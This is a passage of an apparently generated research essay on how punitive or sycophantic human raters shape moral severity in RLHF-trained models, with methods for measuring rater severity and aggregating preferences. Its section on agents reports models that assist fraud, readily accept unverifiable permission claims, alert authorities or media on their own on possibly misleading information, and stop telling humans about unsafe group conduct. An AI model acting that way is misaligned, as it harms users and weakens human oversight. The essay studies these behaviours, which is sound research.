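So a model can be harsh towards absent people and lenient towards users even if its raters aren't punitive, because a tendency to please users is enough to produce both. A developer who tested only confessions would conclude that the slightly punitive raters had made the model too soft, but would conclude that they had made it vindictive if the tests covered only complaints.

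The same arithmetic could separate the two causes. A tester could have each party to a quarrel tell the same story, with the same person at fault in both versions, and record how often raters prefer the harsh reply to each version. Averaging the two log-odds cancels the wish to please and leaves p, which here is (−0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.2. This assumes that the wish to please is equally strong in both versions, which may not hold, since a rater may feel more protective of a victim than of a cheat.

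The evidence that real models behave this way is suggestive but indirect. Rai and colleagues used Social Chemistry 101, which takes some of its situations from forums where people confess, so their material was similar to the posts in the sycophancy tests. The models they tested expected other people to condemn the offender, while those in the sycophancy tests approved of the offender. But the studies used different models and different questions, and a model can predict that a user's neighbours will be angry and still tell the user not to worry about them.

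*Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) reports a more direct test, in which researchers told models to imagine being one of the people in a moral dilemma. GPT-4o's average judgment was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 as the narrator and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent, on a scale where higher scores evidently favour the narrator. A Llama model's scores shifted in the same directions. In each role, the models put more blame on the other person. However, the researchers had assigned these roles, whereas a chatbot that sides with its user does so without being asked.

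Models don't judge people more harshly just because they are absent from the conversation. In *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026) rewrote 550 sentences such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" so that the same claim was about "you", "she", "they" and so on. Models judged the claim fair more often when it was in the third person singular, and less often when it was addressed to "you". They also favoured non-binary people and disfavoured men. These sentences contain no quarrel and no user to please, so the result fits the idea that absent people fare badly only when a user is complaining about them.

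### From a verdict to an action

A model's judgment about whether a wrong deserves punishment can differ from its prediction of whether people will punish it and from its own choice to act. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) describes a test of all three. In each case, someone witnesses an offence by a stranger, an acquaintance, a friend or a relative. The offences range from a padded expense claim to a beating that puts the victim in hospital. Six models answered three questions about each case: whether it is right to report the offence, whether people do report it, and "Do you report it?"

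The models rated reporting an offender as right in more than 90% of cases on average, and answered that they would do it themselves about as often. They predicted that people would report only around half the time, and less often when the offender was a friend or relative. In one example, o3-mini rated reporting a best friend for burglary as right but predicted that people would keep quiet out of loyalty.

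A model's predictions of what people do are therefore a poor guide to what it will recommend. If models predict too much punishment, as Rai and colleagues might have found, a developer could correct that without changing the models' advice. In the reporting test, the advice was stricter than the prediction. A user who asked whether to report his sister for a small false expense claim could get advice that the model would predict most families would reject.

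It is harder to say whether that answer is too harsh, because the researchers didn't ask a sample of the public the same three questions. Four annotators did judge whether 80 of the cases should be reported, but all four agreed on only 61% of them. The models also had to answer yes or no, so they couldn't choose what many people would do, such as telling the friend to own up.

The test also compared four versions of OLMo, an open model, that differed in size and in whether their later training had emphasised following instructions or reasoning. The share of cases in which a version answered that it would report ranged from 53% to 99%. Later training may therefore affect severity considerably, but all four versions had some form of it, and the comparison can't separate the effect of human ratings from the effects of the other differences.

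A change of grammatical person can also alter a decision. *ABHBench* (2026) puts models in the position of an android that has to decide whether to shoot. In one scene, a Mistral model chose to shoot 39% of the time when the text addressed it as the android and 91.5% when the text described the android in the third person. Six other models changed little in that scene. For at least some models, then, researchers can't reliably infer what the model will do from its judgment about what someone else should do.

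### Agents that report wrongdoing

Many AI agents can send email, so they can report wrongdoing as well as judge it. SnitchBench tests whether an agent given evidence of wrongdoing tries to alert outsiders. The programmer Simon Willison, who ran the test in 2025, says its automatic grader looks for the first attempt to contact a government agency or the media. Anthropic warned at about that time that such reporting by its Opus models might be appropriate in principle but could misfire. Dubach's *Your AI Assistant Might Rat You Out* quotes the company's explanation that users may give an agent incomplete or misleading information. A model's mistake could then lead to an investigation of an innocent person.

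A high rate of reporting misconduct is weak evidence of a retributive motive, because an agent may report a dangerous product solely to prevent people from getting hurt. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), which argues that AI agents should be able to report misconduct on principled grounds, describes the purpose of reporting as inviting an investigation to protect the public.

The latest evidence doesn't suggest that agents are becoming more likely to report. *Avalon-M1* (2026) studied agents that learned through rewards shared by a group, testing them repeatedly during training in three situations where they might alert a human.

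| Situation | Reports to humans during training |
|---|---|
| Other agents want to take control from humans | Near zero from step 100 to the end at step 200 |
| Other agents want to attack a system to solve a test | Near zero from step 150 to the end |
| The group is about to release an unsafe product | Lowest at steps 165–170, back to the step-50 level by step 190 |

The agents refused to join the attack or sign off on the product, and one told the group that releasing it would mean "putting a known-fire-risk product into customers' homes". They raised objections with their colleagues but, in two of the three situations, stopped telling anyone outside.

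Earlier work on single agents, cited in the same paper, found that agents also report less when their task is more complex or they have other ways to respond. People also punish less when they have an alternative. High reporting rates in simple tests may therefore be due as much to the lack of other options as to the model's own tendency to report.

Many tests also give the agent a reason to be watchful. *When AI Finds Hidden Messages, Does It Report?* (2026) aims to study an assistant that finds a hidden message during other work and has no duty to look for one. The paper contrasts this with an earlier case in which researchers assigned an agent to spy and it reported secret coordination. An assistant without such an assignment is much closer to the uninvolved observer in the punishment experiments, and its behaviour would be better evidence of what a model does unprompted.

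Agents can also be too lenient toward wrongdoers. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, a set of case studies of leading models by Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), describes failures that include assisting fraud as well as coaching whistleblowers. The cases were chosen to illustrate problems, so they don't show how common either failure is. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 cooperates with human misuse somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, and more readily accepts a user's unverifiable claim to have permission. This behavior is closer to the leniency in the sycophancy tests than to punitiveness.

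The decline in reporting among the agents with shared rewards is hard to trace to raters of any kind. The researchers hypothesize that training never rewarded the agents for pursuing aims outside the group, such as alerting someone external, and so biased them towards dealing only with one another. If so, developers who want such agents to report would have to reward reporting during this stage of training, and making the raters stricter or more forgiving would do little to help.

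## Finding punitive raters and changing the rating task

A developer doesn't need a finished model to check whether its raters are too harsh, because much of the evidence is in the ratings. Counting how often each rater condemns isn't enough, since some raters are given worse wrongs to judge than others. Exam boards have the same problem with strict and generous markers, and they have a standard way of dealing with it.

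### Measuring severity

The simplest model gives every item a seriousness s and every rater a severity v, and adds them:

log-odds that the rater condemns the item = s + v

The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the probability of condemning divided by the probability of not condemning. Suppose Ada has a severity of −1 and Ben a severity of 1, and both judge three wrongs.

| Wrong | Seriousness | Ada condemns | Ben condemns |
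|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a pen home from the office | −2 | 5% | 27% |
| Lying about the price of the motorbike | 0 | 27% | 73% |
| Stealing from a charity box | 2 | 73% | 95% |

Ben's odds of condemning are about 7.4 times Ada's for every wrong. If Ada judges only the lie and the theft, and Ben judges only the pen and the lie, each condemns 50% of the time on average, so a simple count would make them look equally severe. We can see the difference only by comparing their responses to the lie, the one wrong they both judged.

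This is why Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, insist that raters' assignments overlap. Preference data often lack this overlap. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes its dataset as the first collection of preferences with prompt-level overlap, with at least ten people judging each of 2,582 prompts. The developer also needs many verdicts from each rater. If a rater condemns about half of 100 items whose seriousness is already known, the estimate of her severity has a standard error of about 0.2.

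The same formula works for preference comparisons, where s is how strongly an average rater favours the harsher of two replies and v is the rater's own lean towards harshness.

In practice, the model also includes terms for the question asked and for each step on the rating scale. OpenAI had collected 6,312 ratings of news summaries from 15 trained raters to compare AI models, and Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish fitted a version of the statistical model to these ratings. After they adjusted for severity and for some raters' habit of avoiding the ends of the scale, two AI models trained on human feedback ranked above all the others and above the human-written summaries. An older AI model had beaten both on raw averages. The researchers call this a proof of concept, but it shows that a few strict raters can change which AI model looks best.

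A single severity score may not describe a rater well, because severity can vary with the kind of judgement. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models label hateful comments and placed the models on a scale set by human annotators. All nine found hatefulness more readily than the median person did. (The paper uses "severe" in the opposite sense, for raters who are slow to flag comments.) But the models were especially quick to call a comment hate speech and slower than expected to say that it dehumanised people or called for genocide. A human rater could likewise be hard on thieves and easy on liars, so it makes sense to estimate severity separately for each kind of wrong. Severity can also drift over time, as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) warns, and *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) criticises common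 models for ignoring the order in which raters work. Repeating some items every few weeks would reveal drift.

### Severe compared with whom

The zero point of the severity scale is arbitrary. Adding 1 to every rater's severity and subtracting 1 from every item's seriousness leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the ratings alone can't show whether the raters are harsh or the wrongs are serious. Ben is harsher than Ada, but if the public's average severity on this scale were 1.5, both would be more lenient than the public.

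Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish suggest flagging the most extreme 2.5% of raters at each end. That is a reasonable way to choose whom to retrain, but it flags 5% of any workforce, however good, and misses any harshness that all the raters share. To find excess punitiveness, a developer has to compare the raters with a baseline on the same scale, for example by having a sample of the public judge the same items.

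A rater's severity can also reflect a moral outlook. *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes* (2024) found that annotators with more authoritarian attitudes were more likely to label items sexist, and it suggests that support for social hierarchy and resentment of feminism may explain why others were more lenient. Neither group is an obvious standard for everyone else.

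### When leniency looks like error

Many projects use a method that treats disagreement as error. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, wanted to estimate how often individual observers make mistakes in patient records when nobody knows the true answer. Applied to verdicts on wrongdoing, the method usually runs like this:

1. Take the majority's verdict on each case as the provisional truth.
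2. Estimate how often each rater departs from it, separately for guilty and innocent cases.
3. Work out the probable truth again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers settle.

Suppose ten raters judge 100 cases. They all acquit in 40 cases and all condemn in 30. In the other 30, which are doubtful, seven raters condemn and three acquit. The method settles on a guilty verdict in every doubtful case, so the three lenient raters appear to have missed half of the 60 guilty cases. The conventional quality score, which *CROWDLAB* (2022) sets out, averages a rater's accuracy over the possible true answers. The harsher raters score 1 and the lenient ones score (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75. A platform that dropped everyone below 0.8 would lose all three lenient raters, leaving nobody to object in doubtful cases. If most raters had been lenient, the harsh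 ones would have looked unreliable instead.

The method makes sense for a diagnosis, where the patient either has the disease or doesn't, but it is much harder to defend when people disagree about what a cheat deserves. It also treats every case as equally hard, as *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) points out. Disagreeing with the majority therefore counts against a rater as much in a doubtful case as in a clear one.

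Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, simulated 150 annotators, a fifth of whom held a different view on divisive items. Dawid and Skene's method and four others recovered the majority's view well, but they got the minority's view wrong more often as divisive items became more common. A severity estimate at least doesn't treat either side as mistaken. A platform could use it to keep a range of raters, much as *Who Decides What Is Harmful?* (2026) selects annotators from five bands between strict and lenient.

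### Items that show what a rater is punishing

A severity estimate can show that Ben condemns more than Ada, but not why. Specially written items could help explain the difference. Researchers have tested the ideas behind the four kinds proposed below on other people, but no study appears to have tried these items on people who compare model replies.

| Diagnostic item | What a harsh choice suggests | Who has been tested | Status for raters |
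|---|---|---|---|
| The same wrong with different sanctions | How much punishment the rater wants once the victim has been repaid | Online workers, in games and crime stories | Proposal |
| A sanction the offender never learns of | A retributive motive | Young men and children, in games | Proposal |
| Harmless but disliked conduct | Dislike of the person or the conduct | Online participants, in a game | Proposal |
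| Generous conduct | Antisocial punishment, or dislike of inequality | Students and other observers, in games | Proposal |

To vary the sanction, the item could state that the man with the motorbike has already repaid the 200 dollars. The replies would then range from dropping the matter to telling everyone he knows. *Why we don't always punish* (Heffner and FeldmanHall, 2019) gives a reason to mention the repayment. Online players learned that someone had kept 90 cents of a dollar and left them 10. They could punish the other player by swapping the two amounts, or let that player keep the 90 cents and take some compensation for themselves. The share who chose to punish was almost 50 percentage points lower when the compensation was the full 90 cents than when it was minimal. People deciding for someone else behaved similarly. So a rater who still wants the man exposed after he has paid is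 probably not just trying to help the friend.

These items are more useful than a severity score because each answer names a sanction. The developer can ask the public the same question and report, for example, that raters want a warning to friends where most people would want only an apology.

As an example of a hidden sanction, suppose a sports club owes the man 50 dollars and he has forgotten. The treasurer has heard about the lie and could quietly give the money to charity. One reply approves of this, and the other advises paying him. The money must not go to the cheated friend, since that would be compensation. Nobody else may hear of it, because a punishment can also discourage people who see it. For that reason, Twardawski and Hilbig (2020), in *The motivational basis of third-party punishment in children*, varied what a bystander learned as well as what the offender learned.

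Asking raters about their motives would be easier, but in the experiment by Crockett and colleagues, people's reports of deterrence correlated with the matching behaviour (r = 0.417) and their reports of retribution did not. The hidden item also has a weakness, because people may punish in secret out of a habit of protecting their reputation, as *Does suffering suffice?* points out.

*Third-Party Punishment* (Tan and Xiao, 2018) separated the motives by timing instead. Players in a prisoner's dilemma could propose to fine each other, and an observer approved or refused each fine. Some observers knew the players would see their decisions before playing, so a fine could deter defection. Others knew the players would see them only afterwards. Individual observers approved 59% of fines on defectors when the fines could deter and 57% when they couldn't. With 31 observers in each condition, the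 experiment could have missed a moderate difference. Approving a fine cost the observer nothing, which makes the experiment closer to rating than most games are.

An item about harmless conduct might describe a user who has painted his house bright purple, which the local rules allow but the neighbours hate. The British participants who destroyed other people's bonuses merely for using a language model were reacting to similarly harmless conduct. An item about generosity could describe a user who gives away his bonus. A harsh choice on this item may reflect a dislike of unequal splits. *Observing others give & take* found that observers more often punished people who gave away more than half than people who shared equally, apparently for that reason. The item therefore needs a second version in which the gift leaves both people with the same amount. If a rater objects to that gift too, the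 harsh choice is harder to excuse as a dislike of inequality.

### Raters' own views or a written standard

Before rewriting the task, a developer has to decide whose judgment it wants. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, argue that a project should either invite annotators' own views, as a survey does, or have them apply a written standard even if they disagree with it. Their term for the survey approach is "descriptive", which differs from the sense used here for the descriptive labels Balagopalan and colleagues collected, which record whether a feature is present.

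To compare the approaches, they had three groups of 20 annotators label the same 200 tweets as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Agreement beyond chance (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply the criteria for hate speech, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

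The short definition didn't help, so an instruction such as "choose the fairer reply" would probably leave raters' punitive views in place, even though the developer would believe it had set a standard.

Detailed guidelines would do more to limit the effect of a rater's own severity, but the values the model learns would then depend more on who writes them. If the guidelines said that every cheat must be exposed, annotators could agree almost perfectly, and the model would learn that rule more reliably. At least outsiders can read a written rule and object to it, which they can't do with the private opinions of several thousand raters. Guidelines also have gaps, which raters have to fill with their own judgment.

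Asking raters for their own views is the better way to find out how punitive they are, but Röttger and colleagues note that representing a population takes dozens or even hundreds of people per item. A sensible compromise would be to survey the public on a few hundred cases, write the standard based on their answers, and have raters apply it to the remaining cases.

### Changes to the task

The simplest change is to ask raters directly for the judgment the developer wants. Balagopalan and colleagues found that workers reported fewer violations when asked directly whether someone had broken a rule. Some evidence also suggests that raters' answers to one question can reflect their views on another. In *Who and What?* (2026), annotators rated a post more toxic if they thought it should be removed and less toxic if they didn't mind seeing it. Raters of the motorbike case could answer separate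 questions about whether the man did wrong, what should happen to him and which reply would help him most. If they could record their disapproval separately, they might be less inclined to express it by choosing the harsh reply, though nobody has tested this.

Only indirect evidence supports giving raters the context and the other side of the story before they rate. Observers punished less when they couldn't tell whether a split was unfair, and Röttger and colleagues cite a study in which targeted prompts reduced racial bias in hate speech labels without eliminating it. *BiasX* (2023) tested explanations written to help content moderators, but leaves open whether they would narrow the differences between moderators with different politics. If a rater learns that the colleague in a complaint had a good excuse, but the reward model receives only the complaint, the reward model can't learn why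 the rater was lenient. The extra facts should therefore appear in the prompt too, or raters should see only a reminder that there may be another side.

Requiring raters to give reasons has better support. In the experiment by Lerner and colleagues, anger had less effect on people who expected to have to justify their verdicts. Tan and Xiao also had groups of three discuss each fine until they agreed. When fines on defectors couldn't deter, the groups approved 24% of them, compared with 57% for individuals. The groups approved 43% when the fines could deter.

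Discussion may explain less of this than it seems to. If each of three people independently favours a fine 57% of the time and any of them can block it, about 19% of fines go through (0.57³), not far from the groups' 24%. A veto doesn't explain why groups were more willing to approve fines that could deter, so they may have thought more about what punishment was for. But that difference was only marginally significant (p = .06), and group discussion would be expensive for routine ratings. Asking raters for written reasons on a random sample of choices would cost much less.

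A rater choosing between a stern reply and one that excuses the cheating can't indicate that the wrong needs no comment. Developers could add a button for "no response to the wrong is needed", or a third reply that simply answers the user's question. Eriksson and colleagues found that people in many countries prefer to do nothing about minor offences, which suggests that many raters would use such an option. Even when imposing fines cost nothing, individuals in Tan and Xiao's experiment refused more than 40% of those proposed for defectors. No one seems to have measured how this option changes preference data. It could also attract raters in a hurry, so developers would need to check how quickly raters choose it.

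Questions about feelings should come after the choice, if they appear at all, because people punished slightly more after reporting their emotions. The order of other questions may matter too. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of their questions, the four least capable of the nine language models became significantly less likely to rate text as hateful. The test didn't include people, so this result supports randomising the order but no stronger conclusion.

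Raters' pay should not depend on their verdicts. In the experiments by Alam and Rai, paying punishers reduced cooperation unless they could punish only unfair offers. A flat fee per comparison avoids paying raters directly for harshness, but bonuses for agreeing with other raters still reward it when the majority is harsh. To catch careless raters, a platform could base bonuses only on comparisons with a factual answer, such as those where one reply gets a sum wrong.

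### Whether to identify raters

Naming raters might make them harsher, since audiences made people more punitive in the experiments with sealed envelopes and petitions. Heffner and FeldmanHall found a likely reason when they asked people to choose partners for a game that depends on trust. Victims who had accepted an unfair split were chosen 73% of the time, but third parties who had accepted one on someone else's behalf were chosen only 45% of the time. An observer who lets a wrong pass seems to condone it, and a named rater might choose the harsh reply to avoid giving that impression. Third parties who had compensated the victim were chosen most often, at 82%, so an audience might also reward a mild reply that clearly helps the person who was cheated.

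Raters can be accountable for their reasons without giving their names. A reviewer who knows a rater only by a code can still ask why she preferred the reply that exposes the man.

Naming raters could also put them in danger. A rater who favors a supportive reply to a gay user could face prosecution in some countries if the authorities found out, and one who judges replies about a local gang might fear retaliation. Some raters would quit, and others would skip such items or pick whichever answer seemed safe. The remaining ratings might agree more closely because raters were afraid, and the developer could mistake this for a shared view.

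### A randomised trial of rater anonymity

Researchers could expand the rating stage of the missing training experiment to separate the effect of being visible from the effect of having to give reasons. They would recruit working raters and assign them at random to four groups:

| | No reasons required | Must explain some choices to a reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Nobody can link choices to a person | The reviewer sees only a code |
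| Visible | Other raters and a reviewer see a first name and photograph | The reviewer also discusses the choices with the rater |

An outside body could hold the link between codes and payments and promise not to share it, so that even the platform couldn't identify people in the anonymous groups. Everyone would earn the same flat fee. Reviewers would ask neutral questions. Raters would know before they started that they might have to answer these questions, but they wouldn't know what the reviewer thinks.

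The trial would run as follows:

1. Every rater anonymously judges ten pairs of replies to confessions and complaints. This measures severity before the groups differ.
2. The researchers assign the groups, and each rater judges 40 more pairs drawn from the same pool. Ten of the 40 are diagnostic items.
3. A week later, the raters judge some of the pairs again in private, and a sample of the public judges them too.

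The main outcome would be the share of harsh replies chosen in the 30 ordinary pairs. If a rater's choices have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, 30 of them carry as much information as about eight independent choices. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 independent choices per group, so a comparison needs about 200 raters on each side, or 400 in total. The same 400 can test both visibility and reasons, because each comparison uses all of them. Detecting a five-point difference between visibility's effect on raters who must give reasons and its effect on those who don't have to would take about 1,600 raters.

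If the visible raters turn out harsher, naming raters is the wrong remedy for harshness. If giving reasons reduces harshness, the researchers still have to compare the raters' judgments with their later ones and with the public's, since the raters may have become too lenient. They should also count skipped items and resignations in each group. If lenient raters leave when they learn that others will see their names, the remaining raters will look harsher even if nobody has changed their mind. The ten anonymous judgments from the start would show whether this had happened. For the raters' safety, the visible groups should judge only topics that could not get them into trouble at home, so the trial would probably underestimate how much exposure silences people.

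## Ways of combining ratings and what each does with a punitive minority

In the earlier example of ten raters, three preferred the harsh reply with probability 0.9 and seven with probability 0.4, so the harsh reply won 55 to 45 when their choices were pooled. With the same ten raters, it would lose under some other aggregation rules.

### Ten raters under five rules

The simplest alternative is to give each rater one vote, for the reply they usually pick. The mild reply then wins by seven votes to three. It also wins if the developer uses the median of the raters' log-odds of choosing the harsh reply, which is ln(0.4/0.6), or −0.41.

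Averaging the log-odds gives extra weight to raters who choose consistently, because log-odds grow quickly as a probability approaches certainty. The three harsh raters are at ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, which raises the average to about 0.38, nearly twice the 0.20 that pooling gives.

A fifth rule judges each reply by its score with the group that likes it least, and picks the reply for which that score is highest. A reward model fitted to the three harsh raters scores the harsh reply 2.20 above the mild one, and a reward model fitted to the other seven scores it 0.41 below. The ratings determine only these gaps, so the developer has to choose where zero lies. If the mild reply scores 0 with both groups, the rule picks it, because the harsh reply would score −0.41 with the seven. If the harsh reply scores 0 with both groups, the rule picks that one, because the mild reply would score −2.20 with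 the three. If zero is halfway between the two replies, the best policy under this rule is to give each reply half the time.

The table shows the reward gap in favour of the harsh reply for these raters and two other groups of ten. For the voting rule, each rater's usual choice counts as one comparison.

| Rule | 3 raters at 0.9, 7 at 0.4 | 7 raters at 0.9, 3 at 0.4 | 7 raters at 0.6, 3 at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
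| Pool all comparisons | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.20 |
| One vote per rater | −0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Average the log-odds | 0.38 | 1.42 | −0.38 |
| Take the median | −0.41 | 2.20 | 0.41 |
| Best for the worst-off group | Depends on zero | Depends on zero | Depends on zero |

The second group has a punitive majority, and the first four rules all favour the harsh reply. The median favours it most, because it is unaffected by how strongly the three milder raters disagree. In the third group, seven raters lean slightly towards harshness and three firmly oppose it. The harsh reply wins under voting and the median but loses under pooling and averaging. The rules that protect a model from a punitive minority therefore also prevent a merciful minority from restraining a punitive majority.

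Voting also has a practical problem, because a developer can't tell from a single click what a rater usually picks. If each of the original ten raters judges the pair once, the harsh reply wins a majority 50% of the time, the mild reply wins 24% of the time, and the rest are ties. Yet *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) reports that many developers replace split judgments with the majority's choice before training. For these raters, that would turn a 55–45 lean toward the harsh reply into about 68–32 among the pairs with a majority. In the training experiment by Ali and colleagues, where majority voting produced more toxic models than keeping every rating, each reply had only about three raters, so many of the majorities must have depended just as much on chance.

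Some rules also reward exaggeration. If one of the three harsh raters starts choosing the harsh reply 99% of the time, the average of the log-odds rises from 0.38 to 0.62, while pooling rises only from 0.20 to 0.24 and the median doesn't change. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses this property of the median. It estimates a separate reward function for each rater, takes the median, and proves that the most a rater can gain by misreporting shrinks as the amount of data grows. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies a more drastic solution, random dictatorship, in which one randomly chosen person decides. In the example, the harsh reply would win three times in ten, and nobody would have a reason to exaggerate.

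A developer who picks a rule for combining ratings also picks how severe the model will be. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) is about who has the authority to pick that rule. It points out that when an AI system is given a group's ratings but no rule, and returns a single recommendation, it has chosen the rule itself.

### Why ordinary training resembles a Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when ordinary preference learning pools ratings of more than two replies, it ranks them by Borda count, the average probability that raters prefer a reply to the other replies. The proof assumes that raters compare all pairs equally often and that the reward model can give each reply any score.

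When the scores fit the data best, each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its actual average win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores and the Borda counts rank the replies in the same order.

This can let a punitive minority's preferred reply win. Suppose a third reply to the man with the motorbike tells his friend to go to the police. Four raters rank the harsh reply first, the police reply second and the mild reply last. The other six rank the mild reply first, the harsh reply second and the police reply last.

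| Reply | Against harsh | Against mild | Against police | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
| Mild | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| Police | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

Six raters in ten prefer the mild reply to the harsh one, but the harsh reply gets the highest score because everyone prefers it to the third reply, the one involving the police. Without that third reply, the mild one would win. If a model happens to write many extreme replies, moderately harsh ones could therefore score higher even if no rater has changed their mind.

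Halpern and colleagues discuss a related weakness in which adding near-copies of a reply can change the scores of the others. One remedy they describe gives less weight to replies that closely resemble many others. Training on the majority's verdict for each pair would also help in this example, since the mild reply wins both its comparisons. This method, known as the Copeland rule, ranks replies by how many comparisons they win. Real reward models follow all these rules only loosely, because they score every reply with the same set of parameters. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that some reward models can score one reply above another that every rater ranks higher.

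### Recording how far raters disagree

Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the data, including who the rater is. Their main example is a chatbot that advises students about college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about a grant for poor students, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less, even though poor students badly need to know about it. A rule that gave more weight to strong preferences would fix this. But the researchers warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". A vengeful minority is an obvious example of such people.

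Distributional preference learning keeps a record of disagreement among raters. The reward model gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one number. One version outputs a mean and a variance, and the other outputs probabilities for a set of evenly spaced scores. Training adjusts the model to make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible, assuming that each comparison draws one score for each reply and the higher score wins. A reply that some raters love and others hate gets a wide range of scores.

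A test of the method used Anthropic's published preference data, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the more harmless one. The model wasn't told which raters had which instructions. In the first version, the text of the replies could explain 0.89 of the variation in the helpfulness data and 0.77 in the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 in the two combined, which showed that the method had detected the raters' different standards.

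The researchers then tested the models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer for 25% of the prompts, and the second version of the new method did so for 32%. When the researchers instead judged each reply by the bottom of its range of scores (the first percentile), the second version's rate fell to 13%. Its accuracy on ordinary helpfulness questions was then 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model.

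No one seems to have tried this on replies about wrongdoing. A cautious score would probably rank a harsh reply lower if only a minority wants it. It would also rank a mild reply lower if a punitive minority finds it outrageous, so the top-ranked reply might be a bland one that barely mentions the wrong. The range also can't show which side of a disagreement has the better case.

### Choosing a jury

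Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the developer decide openly whose judgments count. Their system works in four steps:

1. It learns to predict how each individual annotator would label a new item.
2. The developer fills a jury, usually of 12, by specifying what sort of people should have each seat.
3. The system repeatedly draws annotators who fit the description, predicts their labels and combines them into a verdict.
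4. It reports the median verdict over all these juries, and how often the juries differed.

The system was trained on 107,620 social media comments, each rated for toxicity by five people from a pool of 17,280. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by an average of 0.61 points on a 0-to-4 scale, compared with 0.90 for a standard model that predicts the same rating for everyone. For Black annotators, the error fell from 1.12 to 0.65. When the system was given only the groups each annotator belonged to, the overall error was 0.81, so much of the improvement came from learning about individuals.

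Gordon and colleagues also asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries. Those juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the original data implied, and they changed 14% of the classifications.

To account for punitiveness, the developer could assign jury seats by raters' severity. Suppose a jury of 12 averages its members' probabilities of choosing the harsh reply. With three of the harsh raters and nine of the milder ones, the average is 52.5%. With two harsh raters and ten milder ones, it is 48.3%, so changing one seat reverses the decision. The system can search for the smallest such change, which would at least show the developer how close the case is.

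The jury method leaves the developer to decide how many seats harsh people should have. Most of the moderators took care to include members of the groups that the comments attacked, which is reasonable for judging insults. For theft, the same principle would give seats to people who had been robbed, and the jury would probably become more severe. Assigning seats by race, sex or politics wouldn't control severity well either, because Ali and colleagues found considerable disagreement about toxicity within each of the groups they compared.

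### Protecting the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) turns the rule about the worst-off group into a training method. The system starts with several reward models and assigns each rater to the one that best fits their choices. It refits each reward model to its group and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. It then repeatedly checks which group's reward is lowest and trains the language model to raise it.

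An initial experiment showed that a single reward model can fail a minority. GPT-4 played users with two different sets of preferences. When the two groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted the second group's choices 70% of the time. When the first group was ten times as large, that fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing. Judged by the minority's preferences, a language model trained on that reward model beat the original model in only 45% of comparisons, while one trained with the new method did so in 60%. The new method did not hurt the majority. Judged by the majority's preferences, it won 57.5% of comparisons, compared with 55% for the single reward model.

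These results are less encouraging for punitiveness than they look. That test used no human raters. In a smaller experiment, one group wanted cheerful film reviews and the other wanted short ones, and a review can easily be both. But no reply can both expose the man with the motorbike and protect him. When preferences conflict like this, the outcome depends on where each reward model happens to place zero, unless the developer sets the zero points deliberately.

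The rule also ignores the size of each group. If one rater in a hundred wants every cheat exposed, and the system puts that rater in a separate group, training has to satisfy that person whenever the group's reward is the lowest. This protects people with unusual needs well, but it gives a small vengeful group as much power as a large one. It would also protect merciful raters in a punitive workforce.

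### How much any rule can lose

*Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers should use voting theory to decide who gives feedback, what kind they give and how to combine it. The theory is useful partly because it shows which goals no rule for combining feedback can meet.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how far training can fall short of giving people what they want on average. Distortion is the average utility of the best possible policy divided by the average utility of the trained one, in the worst case, so 1 is perfect. They assumed that each person's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a number b that determines how reliably people choose what they prefer. If each person makes one comparison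 and there are many possible replies, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b)) / (1 − e^(−b))

If people with the strongest possible preference pick the option they prefer 90% of the time, b is ln 9, or 2.20, and the limit is 1.37, so no method can guarantee more than about 73% of the best average utility, even with unlimited data.

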